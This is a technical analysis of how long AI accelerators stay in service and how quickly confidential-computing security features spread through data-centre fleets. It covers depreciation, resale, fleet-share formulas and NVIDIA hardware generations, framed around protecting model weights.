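In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for anticipating the 2008 financial crisis, accused the large cloud companies of overstating their profits. He argued that NVIDIA releases new chips so quickly that its older ones have an economic life of two to three years, while their owners spread the cost over five or six. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to National Law Review, NVIDIA replied that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years, based on the use and longevity they have observed.

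NVIDIA's and Burry's claims are both hard to check. NVIDIA sells the chips and benefits if buyers expect them to last, and part of its reply relies on the same accounting periods that Burry disputes. Burry's figure is based on how quickly he thinks new chips make old ones uneconomic, not on a count of retired chips.

Chris Brightman of Research Affiliates, an investment firm, made a more detailed case for a short life in 2026, estimating that AI hardware loses its economic value over about three years (Tully, 2026, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*). In its second year, an H100 earned a profit of $36,000, a 137% return. In its fourth year, it lost more than $4,400, a return of minus 34%, and the losses grew quickly after that. Brightman accepts that the chips could physically run much longer, but argues that each new generation does far more work per watt.

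Brightman's profit for the second year seems to assume favourable conditions, because it comes to about $4 for every hour of the year after costs, so the chip has to work almost constantly at a good price. The loss in the fourth year may not be a reason to retire the chip. Brightman treats an asset as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, the cost of capital and its depreciation, but the owner has already paid for the chip and can't recover that money by switching it off. If $5,000 of the yearly cost is depreciation, a chip that loses $4,400 on paper still brings in $600 more than its other costs, so its owner would do better to keep it running, at least until the losses grow.

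Prices for used chips give some independent evidence of service life. National Law Review cites press reports that H100 systems sell for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. Spreading a chip's cost evenly over six years would leave half its value after three, and spreading it over five would leave 40%. Unless "less than half" means far less, buyers in late 2025 seem to have expected a few more years of useful work, since they would pay little for a chip near the end of its life. The discount still suggests that the chips lose value faster than they would on a six-year schedule.

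Cloud companies defend longer estimates. Jassy's letter gives a useful life of five to six years for chips, servers and networking gear, and more than 30 years for data centres. He also reports that Amazon's cloud business has more demand than it can serve. Its Trainium2 accelerator has largely sold out, and customers have taken nearly all of Trainium3, which began shipping at the start of 2026. With demand that high, a company has little reason to unplug a working chip unless it needs the space or power for a better one.

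The supply of electricity may determine how long accelerators stay in service. An operator that is short of money will compare chips by computing per dollar, and an old chip it already owns does well on that measure. An operator that has money but cannot get more electricity will compare them by computing per watt. If a new accelerator does three times as much work per watt, an old one does only a third of the work the new one could do with the same power. It would then make sense for this operator to replace the old chip even if it was still profitable.

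Brightman believes that the large cloud companies are in this second position, and that only about a third of their spending expands capacity while the rest replaces what they already had. If replacement means removing old machines, Microsoft's accounts contradict this, since most of its new equipment was added to the old. Brightman may mean more loosely that old capacity loses its commercial value and companies have to buy more to keep up. That would be bad for shareholders, but the old chips would stay in the racks, where they still matter for security.

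Electricity supply is also growing. Jassy wrote that Amazon's cloud business added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 and expects to double its total by the end of 2027. While new sites keep opening, an operator can put new chips there and leave old ones in place. Operators have more reason to retire old chips early if construction or grid connections fall behind chip production.

A service life of five to six years therefore seems a reasonable planning assumption for the large cloud companies, although some chips at sites that are short of power could be retired after three years. These figures cover a chip's whole time in service, and an operator can stop using it for its most sensitive work much earlier.

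### From frontier training to other work

Companies often buy the newest accelerators to train their most advanced models, then move them to smaller training runs, experiments or inference as better chips arrive. The Institute for Progress report *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that recent generations were used for frontier training for about four years on average. If that pattern holds, Hopper chips such as the H100, released in 2022, and the later H200 would remain in use for frontier training throughout 2026.

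The four years apply to a chip generation, but an individual chip may enter service partway through them. Suppose a company installed an H100 in mid-2024 and keeps it for six years. If Hopper stops being useful for frontier training at the end of 2026, the chip spends two and a half years on that work and three and a half on other work. Chips bought near the end of a generation's sales spend most of their service life after that generation has stopped being useful for frontier training.

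The period after frontier training may get longer. NVIDIA used to release a new generation every two to three years and now does so about once a year. IFP expects this to shorten the time each generation spends on frontier training. If operators still keep their chips for five or six years, that leaves more time for other work.

Inference suits older chips because it usually depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. IFP compared the performance per dollar of the H200, a Hopper chip, with that of the B300, NVIDIA's flagship Blackwell chip. The B300 was about 1.5 times better for training. The two were nearly equal for many inference tasks, and the B300 was up to five times better only on the tasks that suited it best. NVIDIA had advertised a 30-fold advantage, but IFP argues that this figure compares a best case for Blackwell with a worst case for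 Hopper.

IFP's comparison uses prices for new chips and largely leaves out electricity, so it favors the H200 more than a per-watt comparison would. But an operator that already owns H200s does not have to buy them. Most inference tasks also do not need the very large, fast networks that Blackwell systems offer, so an operator can divide a former training cluster into smaller groups and run a separate copy of a model on each.

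New hardware has a large commercial advantage for some inference tasks and almost none for others, so commercial incentives alone may not keep companies' best models on their newest chips. A company with more users than it can serve may well run the same model on both generations. That matters for security because the copy on the older chips contains the same weights.

How much this matters depends on the GPU generation. An H100 that moves from training to inference can still use confidential computing, but NVIDIA's earlier GPUs cannot. A company that bought some of those earlier GPUs in 2022 and keeps them for six years will have them until 2028, by which time some of the planners in the previous section expect automated AI research. The company could use them only for models whose weights are already public, but busy operators have a financial reason to make exceptions.

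### Resale

An accelerator retired from one fleet can go into service in another. A large cloud company that needs its electricity for new chips can sell the old ones, and a buyer who pays less than half the original price can make money on work the seller no longer wanted. In a sense, Brightman's economic life starts again, because the new owner has a much smaller purchase price to recover. A chip that loses money for a company that paid $30,000 may be profitable for one that paid $10,000.

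The security risk of a resold chip falls on whoever uses it next. The previous owner's model is not passed on, because the chip's memory loses its contents without power. A small operator may have fewer security staff, less control over who enters the building, and older hosts without the CPU features that confidential computing needs. It may also keep chips longer, as the longer accounting periods at smaller operators suggest. An AI company that rents extra capacity from such an operator during a shortage could send its weights to hardware that a larger provider had already sold.

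Buyers who cannot get the newest chips add to the demand for older ones. IFP wrote its report because the US government was considering sales of new H200s to China. IFP calculated that Chinese companies could use them to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more money. Shortly after the report appeared, Semafor reported that the government would allow the sales. A chip model can therefore remain in use worldwide for years after the leading US companies stop buying it.

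Second-hand sales could also make attacks cheaper. Someone learning to open an H100's package, or to extract the identity key from its fuses, needs genuine chips to practise on and will probably destroy several, so this research costs less as chip prices fall. Data centres may still be relying on the same model to protect weights at that time. An owner who intends to use chips for six years therefore has to consider what attackers could learn from discarded ones in years four and five.

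## How quickly newer chips come to dominate a fleet

A company that keeps each accelerator for five or six years can still have a young fleet if it buys far more chips each year than the year before. The share of its computing capacity with a new security feature then depends mostly on how fast its purchases grow and little on service life. Service life still determines when the company retires its last chip without the feature.

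### A formula for the protected share

Suppose every accelerator a company receives from year 0 onwards has a certain feature, and none of its earlier ones do. Deliveries, measured in computing capacity, grow by the same factor every year, and each chip stays in service for exactly L years. Let r be the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, which makes r about 0.83.

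Deliveries at time t are proportional to e^(rt). The fleet at that time consists of everything that arrived in the previous L years, and adding up those deliveries gives a capacity proportional to e^(rt) × (1 − e^(−rL)). The protected chips all arrived between year 0 and t, and adding up their deliveries gives e^(rt) × (1 − e^(−rt)). Dividing the protected capacity by the capacity of the whole fleet gives, for any t up to L:

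protected share = (1 − e^(−rt)) / (1 − e^(−rL))

With 2.3-fold annual growth and a five-year service life, the protected share after one year is (1 − 1/2.3)/(1 − 1/2.3^5) = 0.565/0.984, or about 57%. This share does not depend on the size of the fleet. Without growth, the formula reduces to t/L, because the company replaces a fifth or a sixth of its chips each year.

| Yearly growth in deliveries | Service life | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
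|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | 5 years | 57% | 82% | 93% | 98% |
| 2.3-fold | 6 years | 57% | 82% | 92% | 97% |
| 1.3-fold | 5 years | 32% | 56% | 75% | 89% |
| 1.3-fold | 6 years | 29% | 51% | 69% | 82% |
| None | 5 years | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| None | 6 years | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% |

When purchases are growing fast, keeping chips for a sixth year changes the protected share of the fleet by about one percentage point at most. Chips in their sixth year make up less than 1% of the fleet because the company was buying far fewer chips when it acquired them. The dispute over whether accelerators last five years or six therefore hardly matters for the protected share while purchases keep growing this fast, but it matters a good deal once they stop growing.

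Protected chips would come to dominate a fleet more slowly if deliveries stopped growing. Suppose deliveries grew 2.3-fold a year until the security feature arrived in year 0, then stayed level. With a five-year service life, protected chips would supply about 46%, 64% and 75% of capacity after one, two and three years. If deliveries also fell by half in year 0, those shares would be about 30%, 48% and 61%, so older chips would still supply just over half of capacity after two years.

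### The unprotected tail

The fleet's tail at time t is the unprotected chips still in service, which arrived between t − L and year 0. The tail's capacity as a fraction of its year-0 capacity is (1 − e^(−r(L−t))) / (1 − e^(−rL)), which is the share formula with L − t in place of t. The next table uses 2.3-fold growth throughout.

| Years since the feature arrived | Protected share, 5-year life | Old capacity still running, 5-year life | Protected share, 6-year life | Old capacity still running, 6-year life |
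|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 98% | 57% | 99% |
| 2 | 82% | 93% | 82% | 97% |
| 3 | 93% | 82% | 92% | 92% |
| 4 | 98% | 57% | 97% | 82% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 99% | 57% |

After three years, a fast-growing fleet with a five-year service life is 93% protected, but 82% of its original unprotected capacity is still running, because the company has added many new chips and replaced few old ones. In a stable fleet, only 40% of the old capacity would remain. More remains in the fast-growing fleet because the company bought most of its old chips shortly before year 0, so most of them retire late.

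Service life matters much more here. Five years after the feature arrives, the tail of older chips is gone if the company keeps its chips for five years, but is still more than half its original size if it keeps them for six.

In early 2020, NVIDIA's Volta generation, which dates from 2017, supplied 96% of the computing power that Epoch AI attributed to NVIDIA's AI hardware. In late 2024 it supplied 2%. Over the same years, the estimated capacity of the Volta chips in service rose, then fell by only about a quarter from its peak. The estimate presumably relies on assumed retirement rates, since nobody publishes a count of retired chips.

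### When older models keep selling

The formula assumes that sales of unprotected chips stop on the day protected ones arrive, but manufacturers normally sell both for a while. If half the capacity delivered in the first two years lacks the feature and all later capacity has it, then with 2.3-fold growth and a five-year life, the protected share is 29% after one year, 41% after two, 75% after three and 90% after four. The overlap lowers the protected share a great deal at first but only a little by the fourth year. Some unprotected chips remain in use until the end of year 7, because the last ones arrive at the end of year 2.

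NVIDIA's latest completed change of generation was faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 and H200 provided 57% of the new capacity from those chips and Blackwell combined in the last quarter of 2024, when Blackwell first shipped in volume. This excludes versions made for China. The older chips' share fell to 20% in the next quarter, then to 12% and 5% in the two after that. In the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $0.6 billion on them, out of about $60 billion on all the AI chips it compared.

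Even with this quick change, many older chips stay in service for years. NVIDIA delivered about 700,000 H100s and H200s in the first ten months of 2025, roughly a sixth of all it had ever sold outside China. The last of them will stay in service until late 2030 if they last five years, or late 2031 if they last six. Buyers also took about 190,000 A100s during 2023, after NVIDIA had begun selling the next model, the H100, which supports confidential computing. Those A100s will run until 2028 or 2029 unless their owners retire them early.

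Production of successive chip models overlaps less at Google than at NVIDIA. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes TPU production as switching quickly from one model to the next, although Google makes separate models for inference and training in parallel. A feature introduced in a new inference TPU would therefore spread through Google's purchases of inference chips faster than a feature introduced in a new NVIDIA chip would spread through purchases by NVIDIA's customers.

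### How well the formula fits

Epoch AI's figures for NVIDIA's installed computing power cover two generations on which the formula can be tested. Ampere, the generation of the A100, first appears in the second quarter of 2020 and made up 49% of the total a year later and 79% after two years. Hopper began shipping in October 2022 and made up 33% in the last quarter of 2023 and 77% a year after that. At 2.3-fold annual growth, the formula gives 57% after one year and 82% after two. It overestimates the share in the first year, when factories are still raising output and older models still sell, but is close in the second.

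Blackwell spread faster. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, again excluding the versions for China, imply that it made up about 58% of the capacity NVIDIA delivered from 2022 to October 2025, only a year after volume deliveries began. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped four million Hopper and three million Blackwell GPUs by then, which would put Blackwell's share nearer 64%.

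According to the Epoch AI page, older generations tend to fall below half of the total around four years after their introduction. This seems to contradict the findings above because the four years are counted from the launch of the old generation, and the new one usually appeared two or three years later. For a buyer who wants to know how fast a new feature spreads, the relevant period starts at the launch of the new generation and is much shorter.

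Growth in sales of AI computing capacity has slowed. Epoch AI earlier estimated that quarterly sales had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 rush for H100s, when capacity sales grew roughly sixfold. In October 2026 it estimated growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. For a five-year life, 2.5-fold growth gives protected shares of 61%, 85% and 95% after one, two and three years, while 3.3-fold growth gives 70%, 91% and 97%. The formula also implies that, under fast growth, the protected share reaches half after about one doubling time.

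Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin generation. Rubin chips had started to ship, but NVIDIA had recorded no revenue from them by the end of July 2026. If a new feature arrived with Rubin, it would be in half of NVIDIA's installed capacity by about the spring of 2027 under the nine-month rule. Hopper took closer to a year and a half, and at that pace the feature would reach half in early 2028.

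The data are weakest for the oldest chips still in use. At the end of 2024, Ampere chips made up 21% of NVIDIA's installed computing power in Epoch AI's older series, but the A100 accounts for only about 6% of deliveries in the newer one. Part of the gap is A100s sold before 2022, which the newer figures leave out, and the rest probably comes from different estimates of sales. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI explains that it does not subtract retired chips because they would change the total very little. That is reasonable for measuring the world's computing power, but it means the data don't show how many A100s remain in data centres.

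### Capacity and the number of chips

The shares so far measure computing capacity. Epoch AI expresses capacity in H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. A Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100s and an A100 as about a third of one. Counting chips instead gives very different shares for the same purchases. The table uses Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of the chips NVIDIA delivered from 2022 to October 2025, excluding the versions for China.

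| Chip | Number delivered | Part of all chips | Part of total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.9 million | 12% | 3% |
| H100 and H200 | 4.3 million | 56% | 39% |
| Blackwell | 2.5 million | 33% | 58% |

Blackwell made up a third of the chips but most of the capacity. The contrast is sharper for Google, which had received about 2.4 million TPU v5e chips and 2.3 million of the newer v6e by October 2025. The v6e accounted for 68% of the TPU capacity delivered since late 2022, and the v5e for 15%.

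Chip numbers also grow more slowly than capacity, because each generation does more work per chip. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the capacity of the H100s, H200s and Blackwell GPUs that NVIDIA delivered in a quarter tripled, while their number rose by 28%. The rows for 1.3-fold growth in the earlier table are therefore a fair guide to chip counts in a fleet like this. A feature that reaches 82% of capacity after two years reaches only slightly more than half of the chips. The gap between growth in capacity and growth in chip numbers can be narrower. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total capacity of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped for Google doubled from the previous quarter, while their number rose by about 65%.

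The conversion to H100-equivalents also relies on chips' rated specifications. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, and for inference it is unclear whether it understates or overstates the contribution of older chips. IFP found that the H200 and Blackwell perform almost equally per dollar on many inference tasks, which suggests that old chips count for more than their rated capacity. For AI agents, they may count for less. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that global capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for all computing capacity. On those figures, at least 78% of the capacity for running agents was less than a year old, compared with about 62% of all capacity.

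### The world's chips and one company's

Worldwide figures do not describe any particular company's fleet. Five cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI ranks Google first, mainly because of its TPUs, so the spread of Blackwell chips is of little use for estimating the protected share of Google's fleet. Estimates for Amazon have a larger error. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March 2026, after Amazon published its own figure.

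The developers of the leading models often own few chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity from cloud companies. The share of that capacity with hardware security features depends on which machines the cloud companies assign to them.

OpenAI's fleet has grown much faster than the world's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates it at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI had therefore added about 77% of its end-of-2025 capacity within the past year, and 94% within two years. It mostly rents on long contracts, so its older chips stay in the fleet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that each year's additions resemble NVIDIA's sales in that year, which implies that Blackwell made up around 70% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of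 2025. The true figure is probably lower, since chips take time to enter use after delivery.

Other large users adopted Blackwell more slowly than the market as a whole. In June 2025 xAI's Colossus site had 200,000 Hopper GPUs and 30,000 Blackwell ones. IFP calculates that Hopper supplied over 70% of the site's computing power, although Blackwell already made up about 44% of NVIDIA's delivered capacity. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still used mainly Hopper chips, and nobody had yet published a model known to have been trained on Blackwell. This is partly because a cluster takes months to build and longer to appear in public records. Still, the most valuable model weights of 2025 were mostly on Hopper chips at a time when Blackwell had more capacity worldwide.

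A developer short of capacity can also expand by taking on another company's older chips all at once, which lowers the share of its fleet protected by the newest features. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which opened in September 2024 and belongs to SpaceXAI, the company formed by SpaceX's purchase of xAI.

A single developer also needs only a small share of the world's chips. The total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and OpenAI used roughly a ninth of that. Old chips elsewhere do not endanger a developer's weights unless the developer rents them.

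### Where the share matters and where the tail does

The protected share determines when a company can move its sensitive work onto protected chips. If a fleet grows 2.3-fold a year and its chips stay in service for five years, it has enough protected chips for a tenth of its work about six weeks after the feature arrives, for half after ten months, and for nine-tenths after 2.6 years. Without growth, the waits are six months, two and a half years and four and a half years. These are minimum times, because a large training run needs its chips in one place with fast links between them. A company whose new chips are scattered over ten sites may have a large protected share but too few protected chips at any one site to train its best model.

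If a company's capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, barring its old chips from sensitive work removes 43% of its capacity for that work after one year and 7% after three. Many companies would refuse to give up that much after one year but would hardly notice the loss after three.

The last old servers in a fleet matter wherever one unprotected machine is enough to do harm. Suppose a scheduler, the software that assigns work to servers, ignores security and starts 20 copies of a model in a fleet that is 93% protected. The chance that all 20 start on protected servers is 0.93 to the power of 20, or about 23%. The company can set a rule that keeps the model off old servers, but it must enforce the rule until the last of them is retired, and an intruder who gets control of the scheduler can try to change it.

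A company cannot require attestation on every server while it still uses chips that lack it. Until those chips are gone, it needs an exception for them and staff who know how to run them. The old machines also need firmware fixes, which the manufacturer may lose interest in providing once those machines make up only 2% of its customers' capacity. The number of old chips is a better measure of this work than their share of capacity, because technicians patch and inspect a weak machine as often as a powerful one.

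A company can also retire its unprotected chips early. After three years of 2.3-fold annual growth, those chips supply only 7% of its capacity, and normal growth would make up for their loss in about a month. Without growth, they would still supply 40%, and replacing them would take two years of purchases. A fast-growing company can therefore retire old chips early far more easily than a stable one, but while demand is high it also earns money from every old chip it keeps.

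## What NVIDIA chips can gain after sale, and at what cost

Epoch AI estimates that Hopper and Blackwell chips, which include hardware for confidential computing, made up about 97% of the computing capacity that NVIDIA delivered from 2022 to October 2025, excluding the versions for China. An operator can use that hardware only if the host, the software and the number of GPUs its model needs all allow it. NVIDIA has removed some of these limits through updates, in one case about two and a half years after the chip first shipped. Others will last until the operator replaces the server.

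| System | First in service | Confidential computing available | What it protects | What no update can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100) | 2020 | Not supported | Nothing in a supported mode | The security circuits NVIDIA added for Hopper |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | October 2022 | One GPU: early 2024. Eight GPUs: about April 2025 | GPU memory and CPU–GPU traffic; attestation covers the GPUs and, in the eight-GPU mode, the switches between them | Inline bus encryption, fast NVLink encryption |
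| Blackwell in eight-GPU servers (B200, B300) | Late 2024 | One GPU: August 2025. Up to eight: by 2026 | The same, plus NVLink traffic | Inline bus encryption where the host lacks support |
| Grace Blackwell racks (GB200, GB300) | October 2024 | Announced October 2026 | Probably Blackwell's GPU features; unclear for the host | A TEE in the Grace CPU |
| Vera Rubin racks | Second half of 2026 | Announced with the system | CPUs, GPUs and the links between them across a whole rack | Unclear so soon after launch |

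### Ampere and Hopper

The Ampere A100 is the clearest example of a chip without confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a product page, lists Rubin, Blackwell and Hopper as supported platforms, but not Ampere. No update can add the missing circuits, so even A100s delivered in 2023 will lack the feature for their whole service life.

Hopper GPUs shipped with the necessary circuits, but buyers had to wait for the software. According to the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, the first mode, for a single GPU, became generally available in February 2024, two months before NVIDIA's public announcement.

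In the single-GPU mode, each confidential virtual machine controls one GPU. When the virtual machine starts, its driver and the GPU's firmware agree on a secret key through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties compute the same key without sending it. The driver then refuses to run any work until either the attestation software or the user marks the GPU as ready. Users who set this mark by hand without performing attestation are not protected by the check.

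The weights, encrypted with the standard cipher AES-GCM, then reach the GPU through a bounce buffer in shared host memory, and results return the same way. When the virtual machine shuts down, the system destroys the keys and clears the GPU.

This mode provides too little memory for the most valuable models. The largest models take up terabytes, while an H100 in NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers has 80 GB of memory. At one byte per weight, 80 billion weights would fill that memory and leave no room for users' conversations.

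Protected PCIe, the later mode, gives one confidential virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server, with 640 GB of memory in total, and the four NVSwitch chips that route traffic between the GPUs. NVIDIA's announcement of the general release is undated, but it lists support for Ubuntu 25.04, which suggests a date of about April 2025. Operators who bought H100 servers with suitable hosts in late 2022 could therefore gain a new protected mode halfway through a five-year service life.

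Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs still goes through bounce buffers. NVIDIA says it left NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. Its announcement describes NVLink encryption as "removed", which suggests that Hopper could encrypt this traffic in some form, but too slowly to be worth using. Attestation now covers the switches as well as the GPUs. Unencrypted data passes through the switches, so a weights owner needs to know that they are genuine and correctly set up.

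Protected PCIe also handles encryption keys less well than the single-GPU mode. AES-GCM needs a different number for each message under the same key, and a system that runs out of numbers has to change the key. NVIDIA (2025), in release notes for its R580 driver, warns that Protected PCIe cannot change keys while it runs. If the numbers run out, the application crashes, so operators have to restart the virtual machine from time to time. NVIDIA adds that a sophisticated attacker with full access to the host could collect encrypted traffic and try to break the key. An inference server that runs for months under one key gives such an attacker more traffic to collect.

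If a model needs more than 640 GB of memory, an H100 operator has to split it between servers. Traffic between the servers leaves the protected machines and crosses the data-centre network, so the operator has to encrypt it separately. Hopper's security features therefore suit small and medium-sized models on a single server much better than the largest ones.

### Blackwell in eight-GPU servers

Blackwell closes the main gap in Protected PCIe by encrypting NVLink traffic between up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. The B300, a later Blackwell model, has 288 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has about 2.3 TB. A model with a trillion weights could run inside the protected machine at one byte per weight.

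This protection also arrived after the hardware. Blackwell began shipping in volume in late 2024. The R580 release notes of August 2025 announced general support for the B200, but only with one GPU per virtual machine, a limit they described as temporary. The white paper from the same month described the eight-GPU mode as supported, but the release notes are probably the better guide to what customers could run, since they cover a specific driver. By 2026, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list for its confidential-container software, included multi-GPU use of the B200 and B300. An operator with B200 servers from the first shipments may therefore have used them for about a year before it could protect a large model.

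Blackwell also adds TEE-I/O, inline encryption support that lets a GPU join the CPU's protected environment directly. TEE-I/O combines two standards. Under the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), the confidential virtual machine and the GPU establish trust before the GPU gets direct access to the machine's private memory. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) then encrypts traffic on the PCIe bus and detects changes to it.

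An operator cannot turn on TEE-I/O with a GPU update alone, because the CPU and any PCIe switch must also support inline encryption. A company that installed B200s beside older CPUs can keep using bounce buffers, but it would need new hosts to use TEE-I/O, which is faster.

Memory encryption varies even within the Blackwell generation. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts the traffic between its processor and its external video memory. The release notes list no such encryption for the B200, whose memory sits inside the sealed package. NVIDIA evidently uses the feature where an attacker could reach the wires more easily. A B200 operator who later wants to defend against attackers willing to open the package cannot add the encryption circuits.

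### The age of the host

An H100 can run in protected mode only with a suitable CPU. NVIDIA's announcement of Protected PCIe and the 2026 list of supported platforms both name the same four processor generations: AMD's Milan and Genoa, and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids (fifth- and sixth-generation Xeon). A server with a fourth-generation Xeon is on neither list, even if its GPUs are identical to those in a supported server.

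The owner of such a server can install a newer CPU if the motherboard accepts one, or otherwise replace the host. Either option is expensive, though much cheaper than replacing eight GPUs, and takes the server out of use for a while. A busy operator may put off the upgrade as long as customers don't ask for the feature.

Host software has been a second obstacle. In August 2025, NVIDIA's setup for Intel hosts still needed a special version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The 2026 list requires Ubuntu 25.10 with its normal kernel. The hardware had not changed, so an operator that found the feature too awkward in 2025 might reasonably try it again.

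An operator can consider the CPU and GPUs separately in most eight-GPU servers, but not in NVIDIA's Grace systems, which join them on one module.

### Grace

Grace, NVIDIA's first data-centre CPU, uses Arm cores. It is the host in the Grace Hopper module and in the GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72, racks in which 36 Grace CPUs control 72 Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA says many of today's largest AI deployments run on these racks. Arm's counterpart to Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Arm introduced CCA with the version of its processor design that Grace's cores follow, so buyers could easily have assumed that Grace had it.

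NVIDIA's Grace CPU does not support Arm CCA, which a customer on NVIDIA's developer forum said Grace-based systems would need in order to use the H100's confidential computing. A reply in the thread, *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, said that NVIDIA had fixed the Grace design before Arm fully ratified CCA, and that getting the product to market quickly mattered more than waiting.

A forum reply is weak evidence by itself, but NVIDIA's technical overview of the Rubin platform supports this one. The overview lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for its successor, Vera.

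The missing CPU feature affected several products because NVIDIA paired Grace with Hopper, then with Blackwell, and then with the improved Blackwell Ultra chips in the GB300. Each of these GPUs had its own security features, but Grace could not create the confidential virtual machine that NVIDIA's software relied on. Two Blackwell GPUs could therefore offer different protection if one was in an x86 server, with an Intel or AMD processor, and the other was in a Grace rack.

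*GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026), a blog post by an engineer who works on supercomputers, reports that Microsoft had the first GB200 NVL72 running in October 2024. It names GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, as the company's first model trained fully on this type of system. Throughout training, the weights of at least one leading model were therefore on machines whose CPUs had no TEE.

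Published statements conflict on whether the Grace Blackwell racks can use confidential computing:

- In another thread on NVIDIA's forum, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a customer asked about a small desktop machine that combines an Arm CPU with a Blackwell GPU. The answer was that it lacks support, and that this limit is specific to that chip. This implies that the larger GB200 does have support.
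- Supermicro's *Secure AI*, marketing from a server maker, advertises the GB300 NVL72 with confidential computing. It names Intel TDX or AMD SEV as the protection on the CPU side, and a rack with Grace CPUs has neither.
- NVIDIA's 2026 list of supported platforms includes no Grace system and only Intel and AMD hosts.
- In October 2026, NVIDIA announced support for Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report.

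The first two claims are unreliable because the forum answer was one line long and Supermicro's page seems to have applied text about x86 servers to a rack that works differently. The lists and the October announcement are consistent if NVIDIA had no supported mode for Grace racks until October and then found a way to offer one that does not depend on CCA.

That way is probably Confidential Bare Metal, which NVIDIA introduced on the same day. On a bare-metal server, the customer's software runs directly on the machine, without the cloud provider's hypervisor. Sina reports that the new mode uses hardware isolation, attestation and access controls, and is meant for developers of advanced models who rent dedicated servers and want to manage their own software. Sina does not explain how the mode protects data on the Grace CPU, or state outright that the Grace racks use it.

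If they do, the protection is weaker than that of a confidential virtual machine. Without a TEE in the CPU, any software running on Grace, including firmware, could read the weights as they pass through. The owner therefore has to check all of that software at start-up and make sure the provider's staff cannot change it later, for example through the management controller. This could stop a cloud employee with ordinary administrator rights, but it protects less against an attacker who gets past the start-up checks.

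It is also unclear whether the support extends to the earlier GB200 racks. Sina's report refers to Grace Blackwell racks in general, but the cloud service it names uses the GB300. Operators of GB200 racks may have to wait for tested firmware, or may not get the mode at all.

The design freeze left the Grace CPU permanently without a TEE, so a GB300 rack installed at the end of 2026 will still lack one when it retires in about 2031. The freeze may also have delayed protection against the cloud provider by two years, from October 2024 to October 2026. Buyers who could not accept that delay could choose eight-GPU Blackwell servers instead, but lost the fast links between all 72 GPUs in a rack. The companies with the largest models have the most use for those links and also the most valuable weights.

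### Vera Rubin racks

NVIDIA presented confidential computing as a main feature of its next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, from the start. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported the launch in January 2026, with systems due from partners in the second half of the year. NVIDIA (2026) announced in March that the chips were in full production. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*, an investor-news summary, reported that NVIDIA was producing more than 1,000 racks a month, or at least 72,000 GPUs, by its autumn conference in Washington. Amazon and Google Cloud were already using some in production.

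The Vera CPU can create a TEE, and the rack extends it across all 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs. NVIDIA's overview lists encryption on the CPU-to-GPU, CPU-to-CPU and GPU-to-GPU links, and TDISP and IDE for PCIe devices. Attestation covers the CPUs, GPUs and network cards, their firmware, the drivers and the running program. NVIDIA supplies the reference values, and a customer can check the reports through NVIDIA's online service or within an isolated network.

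Each Rubin GPU has up to 288 GB of memory, so a rack can hold up to about 20.7 TB inside one protected environment. That is nine times as much as a B300 server and 32 times as much as an H100 server in Protected PCIe mode. Developers of the largest models could fit a whole model in one rack, with room for many users, and send its data over encrypted links. Training runs too large for one rack would still have to send data between racks, but the network cards can encrypt that traffic.

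The first Vera Rubin racks have limits that later updates may not remove. NVIDIA's list of encrypted paths does not include the connection between a GPU and its memory inside the package. The design also treats the CPU and GPUs as one trusted unit, whereas the SL5 task force wants an accelerator to protect itself even if the CPU cannot be trusted. A flaw in the Vera CPU's protections could therefore also expose data on the GPUs. Customers who want accelerators that do not depend on the CPU in this way will probably have to wait for another generation.

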